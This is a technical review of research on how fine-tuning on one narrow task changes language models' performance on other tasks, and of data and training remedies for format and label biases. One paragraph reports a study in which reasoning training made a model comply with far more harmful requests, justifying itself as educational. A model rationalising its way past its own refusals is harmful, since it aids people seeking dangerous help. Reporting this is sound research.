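Fine-tuning on one narrow task sometimes makes a model better at tasks it never trained on. One reason is that pre-trained models have abilities they don't normally show. If a user asks a pre-trained model for a tiramisu recipe, it may continue with a request for a cake recipe, because ordinary text also contains lists of requests. Training on any task that pairs requests with answers might correct this, and the benefit could outweigh the harm from habits the model picks up in training. The fourth premise of the case against task-specific training, that performance on new tasks falls, would then sometimes be wrong.

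### General requests after training on poems

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and OLMo separately on five small datasets: 571 poems, 1,000 recipes, 374 short Python programs, 1,000 solved school mathematics problems and 1,000 chess games. Each example paired a short input, such as the title of a poem or the ratings of two chess players, with the text the model should produce.

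Each narrowly trained model was compared with a version of the same pre-trained model instruction-tuned on LIMA, a set of 1,030 varied requests and responses. Both models answered the general requests in the AlpacaEval test, and another language model judged which response was better. The table shows how often the narrowly trained model won. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

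| Fine-tuned on | Llama-2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |

Training on four of the five datasets made both models much better at general requests, though they remained well behind the instruction-tuned versions. Asked how the US states got their names, the poetry model answered in ordinary prose, and the recipe model wrote a list of states in the style of its ingredient lists. The chess model replied with a chess game, as it did to almost everything. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games start with one of very few moves, which makes the beginning of the training answers highly predictable.

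A higher win rate probably means that a model attempts the task more often, not that it knows more. The maths model's answer about the states was on topic, but it wrongly listed Georgia among the states named after Native American tribes. The maths model also showed output format bias. It ended most of its responses with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training data do, but its win rate was still about ten times that of the original Llama-2.

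### Why so little training is enough

Hewitt and colleagues argue that pre-trained models already connect instructions with suitable responses, and that a small change in their output probabilities is enough to make them follow instructions. As first evidence, they trained models on the LIMA responses with the instructions removed. Llama-2 then won 43.3% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, and OLMo won 43.7%. Since the training data contained no instructions, the models must have learned most of the connection between instructions and responses earlier. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) also uses response-only training to study how well pre-trained models can already process instructions.

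They also checked whether the models gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to another instruction. Llama-2 did so in 80.4% of cases before instruction tuning and 77.4% afterwards. The pre-trained model could already match responses to instructions in most cases, but it gave both responses a lower probability than text that was not a response.

The last experiment involved no training. Hewitt and colleagues wrote a few rules by hand and combined them with Llama-2's own predictions:

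p(w | x) = p_model(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules adjust the score of each token in three ways:

- The score for ending the response rises steadily, reaching +15 after 250 tokens.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed adjustment, such as −5 for "I", which the model often used to begin a mistaken refusal.
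- Any token already used in the response loses 1.5.

Adding c to a token's score multiplies its probability by eᶜ relative to tokens whose scores stay the same, so subtracting 5 from the score for "I" makes it about 150 times less likely relative to those tokens. With all three rules, Llama-2 won 24.4% of comparisons, slightly more than after training on maths. Leaving out any one rule lowered the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

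The rules contain no information about states or recipes, so the content of the answers came from the pre-trained model. This shows that a simple change can be enough to make the model follow instructions. It doesn't show that training on poems causes the same change, because the researchers designed and adjusted the rules to produce this behaviour.

Instruction data in the pre-training text could also explain why these models needed so little help. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama-2. They included OLMo because its developers had not deliberately added such data, and OLMo's results were similar.

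### The contrast with the "True" and "False" model

After training on entailment, mT5 answered even trivia questions with "True" or "False". Its training data covered at least as broad a range of subjects as a set of poems, but the entailment and poetry experiments differ in several other ways.

| | Poetry and maths models | "True" and "False" model |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | Llama-2 7B or OLMo 7B | mT5 13B |
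| Training answers | Hundreds of different texts | Two words |
| Chat markers | The same in training and testing | None |
| Test prompts | General requests with no solved examples | Standard language tasks with one solved example |
| Choice of checkpoint | Best on 56 varied requests | Best on the training task |

The range of training answers is the factor with the most evidence. Palit and colleagues varied only this range in small models and found that it determined whether recall of old facts collapsed or declined slowly. The closest test in a full-sized model is by Yang and colleagues, who used the same Llama-2 model as Hewitt and colleagues. The model generally failed at writing tasks after training on classification, but it could usually still classify after training on writing tasks. Training on news summaries improved its accuracy on entailment, whereas training on sentiment classification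 reduced it.

The choice of pre-trained model also cannot fully explain the contrast, since Llama-2 fails in much the same way as mT5 after classification training. But Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.002, 200 times the rate Hewitt and colleagues used for Llama-2. They also scored classification by label probabilities, which may have hidden some failures.

Training on a small set of labels does not always cause a collapse. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on one dataset at a time using LoRA in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*. Training on classification generally left the length of the model's answers to maths and coding problems unchanged. The chess model shows that training on long answers does not guarantee a gain.

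When Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama-2 on responses alone, replacing the words for "user" and "assistant" in the chat markers with the letters A and B lowered its win rate from 43.3% to 41.8%. The meaning of the markers therefore matters little in this kind of training. They ran this test only for training on responses, not for training on poems or maths.

They also examined how similar the test prompts were to the training prompts. The maths model fully adopted the style of its training data when a request closely resembled a school maths problem, and otherwise showed only traces of that style. This is a correlation, but the experiments with two prompt layouts varied the similarity deliberately and gave compatible results. Similarity cannot be the whole explanation either, because trivia questions have little in common with entailment prompts.

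None of these studies tested how the choice of checkpoint affects the results. Hewitt and colleagues tried between 5 and 20 passes through each dataset and kept the number that worked best on varied requests. If they had kept the model that wrote the best poems, it might have followed other instructions less well.

### One task against three hundred

Hewitt and colleagues showed that narrow training can beat no training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning* that it can sometimes beat broad training too. They trained 296 small add-on networks for a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, each on a single prompt template from one dataset. They compared these "experts" with T0-3B, a model trained on roughly the same data all at once.

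The best expert had trained on Cosmos QA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require common sense. It averaged 54.63 on 11 unseen datasets, against 51.43 for T0-3B. Much of its lead came from tasks that involve choosing the right ending for a story or situation. On HellaSwag, for example, it scored 43.77 against T0-3B's 27.18. It did worse than T0-3B on RTE, scoring 49.53 against 60.61.

Jang and colleagues picked this expert by its results on those same 11 datasets, so the comparison on them favours it. On 13 other tasks it still beat T0-3B by an average of 1.29 points, though it scored higher on only six. Only 7 of the 296 experts beat T0-3B on the first 11 datasets, so training on a randomly chosen narrow dataset would almost certainly have worked less well than training on the broad mixture.

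The type of task also mattered. The best expert at writing tasks, which had trained on summaries of conversations, beat T0-3B by 6.83 points on eight unseen writing tasks but trailed it by 9.15 points on the 11 classification datasets. Jang and colleagues scored classification by label probabilities, which would hide a collapse in output format. Their main comparison has no score for T5 without fine-tuning, so it shows which kind of training is better but not whether either kind made the model worse.

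### A dip followed by a recovery

The length of training can determine whether a study finds a loss or a gain. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The solutions included long passages of trial and error, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. The models went through the data eight times, in 640 steps. The table shows the average of three runs with Qwen3-14B-Base.

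| Training step | Maths (MATH500) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| 20 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% |
| 80 (one pass) | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| 640 (eight passes) | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

All four scores fell sharply at first but had all risen above their starting levels by the end of training. Someone who stopped after one pass would have concluded that training on maths harms instruction following.

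Much of the dip may come from output format. The average response to an IFEval prompt grew from 3,700 tokens to 28,300 by step 20, close to the limit of 32,768, and many responses were probably cut off. By the end of training the average was back to 3,800. The model seems to have copied the length of the training solutions before it learned the reasoning in them.

Instruction following did not always recover. In Granite-4.1-8B-Base, an IBM model, it fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and had recovered to only 42.3% by step 640, while coding rose from 7.8% to 43.8%.

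Repeating a small dataset worked better than using a larger one once. With the number of steps and the batch size held fixed, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% in science and 63.4% in instruction following, compared with 46.8% and 59.8% after one pass through 20,000. This is hard to reconcile with the view that narrow data are the problem, since the smaller dataset was less varied. Repetition may have a drawback that these scores don't measure, because Sheikh found that repeated solutions left a model's reasoning much easier to disrupt with later training.

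### The same problems with different solutions

Ren and colleagues also changed the solutions while keeping the problems the same. One version removed the trial and error and kept only the final explanation. Another used human-written solutions from NuminaMath, which are often short and sometimes skip steps. A separate dataset replaced the maths problems with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B-Base.

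| Training data | Maths | Coding | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Maths, full reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| Maths, final explanation only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
| Maths, NuminaMath solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, full reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 65.4% | 61.3% |

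Training on two of the three maths datasets improved every score in the table, while training on the third lowered every score. All three cover the same narrow domain, so domain bias cannot explain the loss. Ren and colleagues attribute it to the quality of the solutions, though the human-written solutions also differ in style from what a language model would write.

Countdown is an even narrower task, but training on it improved performance in maths, coding and general knowledge, while instruction following fell by about three points. In the Countdown solutions, a model tries combinations, checks them and backtracks from dead ends, and Ren and colleagues think these procedures transfer to the other tasks.

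Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on the full maths solutions, and the larger, stronger models improved more. The smallest dropped from 58.9% to 56.2% in maths and from 9.1% to 7.0% in coding, and it still wrote very long responses. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 22.0% to 33.7%, although Ren and colleagues describe its results as marginal or negative on all benchmarks.

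Ren and colleagues use "asymmetric generalisation" to mean that the same training improves reasoning but weakens safety. Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0% of 300 harmful requests before training, 23.3% after training on the final explanations, and 53.7% after training on the full reasoning. In its reasoning, the model often justified complying, for example by deciding that the request was for educational purposes. They suggest that it had learned to keep looking for a way past any obstacle, including its own tendency to refuse. If so, the same habit helps the model with hard coding problems and makes it less safe.

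### Other recent results on single-task transfer

Training on one task can slightly improve average performance on others. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) trained nine instruction-tuned models on one benchmark in one language at a time, then tested them on four benchmarks in 11 languages. Scores on a different benchmark in the same language rose by an average of 0.81 points, but fell by at least one point in 11.4% of cases. At least three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so these models rarely had to change the form of their answers.

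Krishna and colleagues found larger effects in both directions. Training on product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart, labelled only by sentiment, raised accuracy on GSM8K maths problems from 9.78% to 14.59%. But in a separate experiment with Amazon reviews, a model scored 3.34% on GSM8K, compared with 12.97% in the main results. That difference is larger than any maths gain from classification training, so the gains may not be reliable.

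Training on MNLI cut the model's accuracy on Flipkart reviews from 63.55% to 5.85%. About 5% of the reviews are neutral, and "neutral" is also one of MNLI's labels. A model that labelled nearly every review neutral would get about this score, so label-space bias may explain the loss, though the score alone is not enough to confirm this.

Several recent studies that use reinforcement learning found that training on puzzles or games improved performance in maths. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a model trained with SFT and RL on puzzles, with no mathematics, solved 36% of very hard maths problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 16% before training. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) also found that puzzles helped with maths, but not with coding. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports gains of 21.8% in algebra after training on games, even though the model did poorly at the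 games.

Some of these gains may come from learning to give a usable answer. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), RL on any of several domains raised the maths score of Qwen3-4B-Base by about 20 points. Before training, the model scored 9.64% on GPQA, well below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so it must often have failed to choose an option. But its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly with training on logic and puzzles. Training on science raised its puzzle score only from 1.54% to 3.85%.

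### When the net effect is a loss or a gain

Narrow training often improves performance on new tasks, so the fourth premise does not hold as a general rule. The table lists the conditions that seem to determine whether it helps.

| Condition | Loss more likely | Gain more likely | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Already gives good answers to the test prompts | Has the ability but seldom gives a usable answer | Consistent across studies, but rarely isolated |
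| Range of training answers | A few fixed words or openings | Many different texts | Isolated only in small models |
| Content of training answers | Incomplete or careless solutions | Correct solutions with full reasoning | Tested on the same maths problems |
| New task | Needs another form of answer but has a similar prompt | Accepts the trained form of answer | Tested with different prompt layouts |
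| Length of training | Stops during the early dip | Continues past it | Tested mainly on long maths solutions |

Training on a similar task does not necessarily do less harm than training on a dissimilar one. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared very different tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation. Training on one task lowered performance on another more when both relied on many of the same internal components. Freezing the shared components during training prevented part of the drop, so the overlap caused at least part of it.

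A strong pre-trained model can learn a general procedure from narrow data, but a model that already follows instructions well has more ability to lose. This may be why Hewitt and colleagues found large gains starting from models that barely answered requests, while Shi and colleagues found large losses starting from instruction-tuned models, on tests that require a written response. Most developers now fine-tune instruction-tuned models, so the large gains from 2024 are a poor guide to what they should expect.

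## Reducing the bias by changing the training data

In most remedies that change the training data, the features the model should not rely on vary between examples, and the prompt states what the model needs to know instead. In Sokoban, for instance, the move names were random, and every prompt explained the names used in that example.

Suppose that "True" and "False" swap meanings in a random half of an entailment dataset. If each prompt states which meaning applies, a model can get every example right by using that information, but can do no better than 50% if it ignores it. If the prompts don't state the meaning, no model can do better than 50%, so training teaches it only to guess. Varying only the wording of a question is a milder change, and it had much less effect in the experiments with punctuation.

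### Large collections of tasks

The earliest remedy was to train on a mix of many tasks, each worded in several ways. Wei and colleagues found that FLAN, a model trained this way, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets in zero-shot tests.

The T0 team wanted more varied wording, so it put out an open call, and 36 contributors helped build a collection of 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The prompts only had to be grammatical and clear to a fluent English speaker who did not know the task. In one prompt, the user says they run the website Quora and can merge two questions if both ask the same thing. Some prompts reverse the original task, for instance by having the model write a document that fits a given summary.

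*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports how much this variety helped on 11 datasets from unseen tasks, with the number of training steps held fixed. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on eight datasets and narrowed the spread between prompts on seven. Adding the prompts that changed the task raised the median on nine and narrowed the spread on eight. Adding more training datasets also raised the medians but did not reliably narrow the spread between prompts.

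FLAN's developers had found that extra templates made almost no difference. The T0 team suggests that its results differed because its prompts varied more in length and style. It suggests that this variety, along with a different pre-training method, may also explain why a T0 model with 3 billion parameters improved on unseen tasks when FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model got worse. Neither team tested these explanations.

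### A format shared by a whole collection

Even a collection with thousands of prompts can have its own style. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) gathers 1,616 tasks of 76 types, each with a written definition and examples of correct and incorrect answers. The definitions average 57 words, compared with 25 for the T0 team's prompts and 8 for FLAN's.

They tested several models on 119 unseen English tasks, giving each model the task definition and two solved examples. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference answer.

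| Model or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Copying the answer from a solved example | 28.5 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters, no instruction tuning | 30.2 |
| T0, the same T5 model after tuning on the T0 collection | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, the same T5 model after tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions | 62.0 |

T0 had beaten GPT-3 on most of its own team's test datasets, but on this benchmark it scored only 2.1 points more than the model it started from. Wang and colleagues suspect that the prompts differed too much in style from those in T0's training. Kung and Peng's results on the same benchmark also suggest some kind of format problem, since more than a third of T0's classification answers were not among the permitted labels. Tk-Instruct had an advantage because its training prompts followed the same scheme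 as the test prompts.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of prompt style on their own 3-billion-parameter models by training them on some parts of the prompt and testing them on others.

| Prompts in training | Test: definition only | Test: two solved examples only | Test: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two solved examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

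A model trained on prompts with solved examples did badly when given only a definition, even though it had trained on hundreds of tasks. A model trained on prompts with both did well when either was missing. Its training prompts also had a fixed layout, so varying the layout is not always necessary. A model may only need to learn to use each kind of information that later prompts might contain.

Adding tasks helped much more than adding examples of each task. Scores stopped improving after about 64 examples per task but kept rising with the number of tasks. A smaller T5 model trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks (48.4). The kind of task also matters. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports that a model tuned on the FLAN collection did best on tasks related to that collection and worst on those furthest from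 it.

### Several wordings and answer forms for one question

Researchers have recently studied how best to use many templates, as well as how many to write. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared ways of filling batches, the sets of examples used for each update to the model. Using only one template per batch was the most reliable. Compared with training on a single template per dataset, it raised the score on each test dataset's worst template, averaged across the datasets, from 21.0 to 36.3 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 30.8 to 44.9 for Qwen3 0.6B.

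Putting every version of the same example into one batch worked less well. It narrowed the gap between the best and worst templates, but mainly by lowering the best scores. The updates from different versions were broadly similar (average cosine similarity 0.54), but for 57% to 64% of the weights at least two of them had opposite signs, so averaging cancels part of each update.

A model can have a high average score and still be sensitive to the wording of its prompts. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that a template is rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variation in a model's results on individual examples came from the particular combination of template and example, so a user cannot avoid the problem by finding one good template. Training on varied templates raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variation.

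Training data can also vary the form of the answer. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained GLM4 and Llama 3.1 models on the same questions in several equivalent forms. The models became more accurate and more consistent across forms. Training on multiple-choice questions alone brought little benefit and sometimes made the models less consistent. Rewriting about 30% of the training questions often produced most of the gain, so this remedy for output format bias takes little effort.

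NVIDIA has used varied prompts in a production model. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) reports that the scores of early Nemotron models varied by up to 15 percentage points depending on how the same question was phrased. The developers generated interchangeable instructions that differed in properties such as tone, length and position, and checked that each one matched the required answer format. They used these instructions for 75% of prompts when training Nemotron 3 Nano, and standard ones for the rest. The variation between phrasings fell by about half on tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics and coding. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the model also went through much other training, but it shows that the remedy is practical at scale.

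### Random symbols as labels

Varied templates usually keep familiar label words, and a model can often guess the task from those words alone. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, took this help away. They built training prompts from 22 classification datasets in three steps:

1. Put between 2 and 10 solved examples of each class into the prompt, followed by an unsolved one.
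2. Leave out the instruction.
3. Replace each label, throughout the prompt, with a random choice from about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and unrelated words.

One prompt might use "832" for positive film reviews and "cabin" for negative ones, and the next would use two other symbols. The model can answer only by inferring the symbols' meanings from the solved examples.

They applied this training to Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned Google model, and tested it on 11 datasets that neither round of tuning had used. The table gives accuracy before and after. All test prompts contained solved examples, and any arbitrary labels were new to the model. Guessing would score 42.4%.

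| Test prompt | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and ordinary labels | 63.9 → 57.6 | 74.3 → 75.5 | 82.2 → 84.4 |
| Ordinary labels, no instruction | 61.6 → 54.3 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 77.4 → 78.8 |
| Instruction and arbitrary labels | 42.4 → 58.2 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 |
| Arbitrary labels, no instruction | 44.2 → 52.8 | 50.5 → 60.3 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

The largest gains came on prompts that combined arbitrary labels with an instruction. The training prompts had no instructions, so the models had learned more than the layout of the training data.

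However, this training lowered the smallest model's accuracy with ordinary labels by 6 to 7 points. Wei and colleagues suggest that it overrode some of what the model already knew about those words. Training on only one or two datasets also lowered accuracy with ordinary labels, even in larger models, so using thousands of label words does not make up for a lack of varied tasks.

The same study tested whether models follow solved examples that swap the usual labels, such as by labelling favourable reviews "negative". Pre-trained models could do this to some extent, but after instruction tuning they scored far below chance because they kept using the labels in their normal sense. Symbol tuning raised the instruction-tuned models' accuracy by 26 to 34 points, to at least the pre-trained level, although the average was still not significantly better than guessing. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners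 for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that prompting alone still performed badly on swapped labels, and that fine-tuning with solved examples in the prompt worked much better.

Symbol tuning trained the models only on classification, but it also made them better at inferring a rule for changing a list of numbers, such as removing the last number, and writing out the result. The smallest model improved by 18.2 points and the largest by 3.6. So training on single-label answers does not have to stop a model from producing other kinds of output, at least when the labels keep changing and the model has already been instruction-tuned.

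### Familiar labels with shuffled definitions

In *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning*, Agrawal and Ganapathy (2025) fine-tuned SALMONN, a language model that accepts speech, to classify recordings. They kept ordinary label names but changed their definitions between training batches. For example, the prompt might define "neutral" as any hint of approval in one batch and any hint of criticism in the next. The solved examples in the prompt followed the same definition, so the model had to read the definitions or infer them from the examples.

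They compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with a version that replaced the label names with symbols such as "alpha" and "beta". The table gives F1 scores with five solved examples in the test prompt.

| Training task | Test task | No fine-tuning | Ordinary labels | Symbols | Shuffled definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Purpose of each utterance | 12.5 | 19.3 | 22.6 | 47.0 |
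| Sentiment | Names of people, places and so on | 1.1 | 11.4 | 17.3 | 21.5 |
| Purpose of each utterance | Sentiment | 28.3 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 45.8 |
| Purpose of each utterance | The same | 12.5 | 52.5 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
| Sentiment | The same | 28.3 | 64.7 | 63.2 | 54.3 |

Shuffled definitions gave the best result on all three unseen tasks, though only by a small margin on sentiment. Symbols helped much less on the first task in the table. If each class kept the same symbol throughout, as seems to have been the case, the model could memorise what each symbol meant even though the symbols were arbitrary.

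With five examples, even ordinary fine-tuning improved results on unseen tasks. With one, ordinary fine-tuning on sentiment lowered the score for identifying the purpose of each utterance from 31.6 to 24.2, whereas training with shuffled definitions raised it to 41.1. The original model, oddly, did worse when it was given more examples, which is why ordinary fine-tuning compares favourably with it at five examples but not at one.

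Shuffling lowered the five-example scores on the training task itself by 7 to 10 points compared with ordinary labels, so a developer who needs only that task has no reason to use it. The experiment covers only one model and three tasks.

Solved examples can encourage a shortcut. *Contrast Matters* (2026) examined which examples to include in the prompt during meta-training. Models trained with randomly chosen examples gained little from a closely related example at test time, while models trained with only similar examples tended to copy the label they saw. Training with prompts that contrasted examples avoided both problems, because neither ignoring the examples nor copying from them always worked.

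### Predicting the instruction from the answer

Flipped learning, the method behind the reverse-trained model in the test with 20 pairs of label words, changes which part of the data the model predicts. An ordinary classifier reads an instruction I and an input x, and picks the label l with the highest P(l | I, x). A flipped model reads the input and a possible label, predicts the instruction, and picks the label that gives the highest P(I | x, l).

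Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(l | I, x) = P(I | x, l) · P(l | x) / P(I | x).

The denominator is the same for every label. If P(l | x) is also the same for every label, meaning that all labels are equally likely before the model sees the instruction, both methods pick the same label. The advantage of flipping is that the model never has to produce a label, so training cannot directly make it favour writing "yes" or "no".

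Ye and colleagues found that this version introduced a shortcut of its own. The trained model predicted the instruction equally well whether the label was right or wrong. This makes sense, because either "True" or "False" is enough to suggest that the question was a true-or-false one. They therefore added a penalty for predicting the instruction from an incorrect label l′. The full loss is

L = −Σ log P(Iₜ | x, l, I₍<ₜ₎) − λ Σ log(1 − P(Iₜ | x, l′, I₍<ₜ₎)),

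where the sums run over the tokens of the instruction and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

On 14 unseen tasks, the 11-billion-parameter flipped model averaged 55.2%, compared with 46.8% for T0 at the same size. The training settings explain part of this gap. At 3 billion parameters, T0 scored 42.6%, a model trained in the ordinary direction with Ye and colleagues' own settings and data scored 43.8%, and the flipped model scored 48.6%. Comparing the last two suggests that flipping added 4.8 points at that size. On RTE, which used the familiar labels "yes" and "no", the flipped model did slightly worse than the one trained in the ordinary direction, as expected if the method mainly helps with new labels.

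Flipped learning needs a list of possible answers to compare, so it does not directly apply to open-ended writing. It also needs to separate the instruction from the input, which is difficult when a template mixes them.

### Training examples from ordinary text

PICL ("Pre-training for In-Context Learning") is a more radical change because it takes its training examples from ordinary text. It relies on the observation that many paragraphs contain an example of a task without naming the task. A paragraph with a question and its answer is an example of question answering, and one with a footballer's name, birth date and club is an example of recalling facts. Several paragraphs of the same kind in a row resemble a prompt with solved examples.

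**Finding paragraphs that share a task.** Gu and colleagues split web pages, Wikipedia articles and books into 80 million paragraphs. They then trained a small language model, the encoder, to turn each paragraph z into a list of numbers E(z), so that paragraphs with the same task get similar lists. Ordinary paragraphs have no task labels, so they trained the encoder on 37 labelled datasets, written out as text with 320 different prompts. For an example z₀, another example z⁺ of the same task, and a set of examples z⁻ of other tasks, the loss is

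−log [ e^{E(z₀)·E(z⁺)} / ( e^{E(z₀)·E(z⁺)} + Σ e^{E(z₀)·E(z⁻)} ) ].

The loss falls when z₀ is closer to z⁺ than to the z⁻ examples. An encoder could achieve this just by matching the wording of the prompts, since "Guess the sentiment" appears only with sentiment tasks. To prevent this, some of the z⁻ examples combine the prompt of z₀ with content from a different task, such as a summary.

**Joining and filtering.** For each paragraph z₀, the method retrieves the 20 paragraphs with the most similar lists and places as many as fit in front of it. A filter then keeps the joined text only if its score is above zero:

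s = [ log P(z_k ⊕ … ⊕ z₀) − Σ log P(zᵢ) ] / length,

where ⊕ joins paragraphs and P is the probability according to GPT-2 Large. A positive score means that the paragraphs are easier to predict together than separately, so the earlier ones contain something useful about the later ones. The filter removed about 24% of the joined texts.

**Training on a mixture.** The model learns to predict every token of the joined texts, whereas MetaICL learns to predict only the answers. It also continues to train on complete, ordinary documents. The overall loss is

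L = α L_joined + (1 − α) L_documents,

with α = 0.5. Larger values of α gave worse results, which Gu and colleagues attribute to biases that the encoder brings into the joined texts.

### How PICL compares with meta-training

The table shows average results for GPT-2 Large, which has 770 million parameters. The classification scores are accuracy on seven datasets, and the last column is ROUGE-L on the 105 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions.

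| Further training | Classification, four examples | Classification, eight examples | 105 varied tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 58.2 | 34.3 |
| Ordinary documents | 57.2 | 58.8 | 34.6 |
| MetaICL, on labelled datasets | 60.0 | 60.0 | 35.3 |
| PICL | 64.4 | 63.9 | 37.6 |

MetaICL beat the untouched model in all three columns, but by a smaller average margin than PICL. The pattern of wins on yes-or-no tasks suggests that label-space bias limited MetaICL's gains, but the averages alone cannot show why PICL did better.

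PICL also uses labelled data. Gu and colleagues trained its encoder on 37 datasets and trained MetaICL on the same ones. Their experiment therefore compares training the model directly on labelled examples with using those examples to train the encoder, which selects the model's training text. They acknowledge that the encoder inevitably has some bias from these datasets.

Changes to the search tool show how much PICL depends on it:

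| How the method chose paragraphs | Classification, four examples | 105 varied tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.7 | 29.3 |
| By shared words | 59.2 | 34.5 |
| By similar meaning | 59.0 | 35.0 |
| By task, encoder trained on 7 datasets | 61.6 | 35.4 |
| By task, encoder trained on 37 datasets, no mismatched prompts | 62.2 | 36.4 |
| By task, full method | 64.4 | 37.6 |

Training on randomly joined paragraphs lowered the score on varied tasks by 5 points compared with no further training, even though the text was as broad as in the full method. Broad text is evidently not enough, and earlier paragraphs also have to help with later ones. When its encoder was trained on only seven datasets, PICL scored about the same as MetaICL on the varied tasks, so most of its advantage there came from training the encoder on many labelled tasks.

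The benefit also seems to be smaller for larger models. With four examples, PICL raised average classification accuracy by 9.2 points for a model with 770 million parameters, 6.7 points for one with 1.5 billion, and 5.1 points for one with 2.7 billion. The largest model came from a different family, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. All three models are small by current standards, and Gu and colleagues did not test very large ones because of the computing cost.

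### Later work on arranging pre-training text

Later methods also place related texts together, usually for other purposes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes several that group similar documents to help models handle long inputs. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) joins a document to several machine-written rephrasings of it, and found that putting the original last worked best. This method requires no search because the related texts are known in advance. All these methods group texts by content or origin instead of by task, so their results do not test Gu and colleagues' claim about bias.

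*From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports an experiment closer to PICL's aim, using text written to make the context necessary. The experiment continued pre-training a 360-million-parameter model on about a billion tokens of text, 3% of which consisted of artificial documents that define word endings and then use them. In one version, each document required a combination of endings that it had not yet shown. Training on this version improved the model's results on two kinds of task outside the training text, artificial codes and Quechua, by at least the margin the researchers required, while ordinary documents did not. However, it did not clearly beat a version in which each document had already shown every combination on a different word. A small amount of such text can therefore improve in-context learning without labelled tasks, but the experiment did not establish that the unseen combinations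 caused the improvement.

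## Reducing the bias by changing the training procedure

Varying the training data takes work, and some developers have only one dataset in one layout, but they can still change how a model learns from it. Some procedures store the format outside the model's weights, some limit which weights can change, and others keep the model's answers close to those it gave before task-specific training.

### A removable prompt for the format

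Wang and colleagues, whose mT5 model answered everything with "True" or "False", built a remedy on the order of learning they had observed. If training teaches the format first, a small add-on can learn it in the model's place, and the user can later remove the add-on. Their method, ProMoT ("prompt tuning with model tuning"), has two stages:

1. Freeze the model and train a soft prompt, a short series of vectors that sits in front of the input where words would normally be.
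2. Freeze the soft prompt, leave it attached, and fine-tune the model itself on the same data.

Afterwards, the user attaches the soft prompt for tasks in the trained format and removes it for all others.

The earlier calculation for "True" and "False" suggests why this could work. By the start of the second stage, the soft prompt already makes the model give most of its probability to the two permitted words. The average update to the weights is then small, and the model mainly has to learn which word fits which input.

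The table shows some of the results with one solved example in the test prompt.

| Test task | Before training | Standard, entailment | ProMoT, entailment | ProMoT, French translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB (entailment) | 46.43 | 73.21 | 66.07 | 41.07 |
| TriviaQA | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 | 13.63 |
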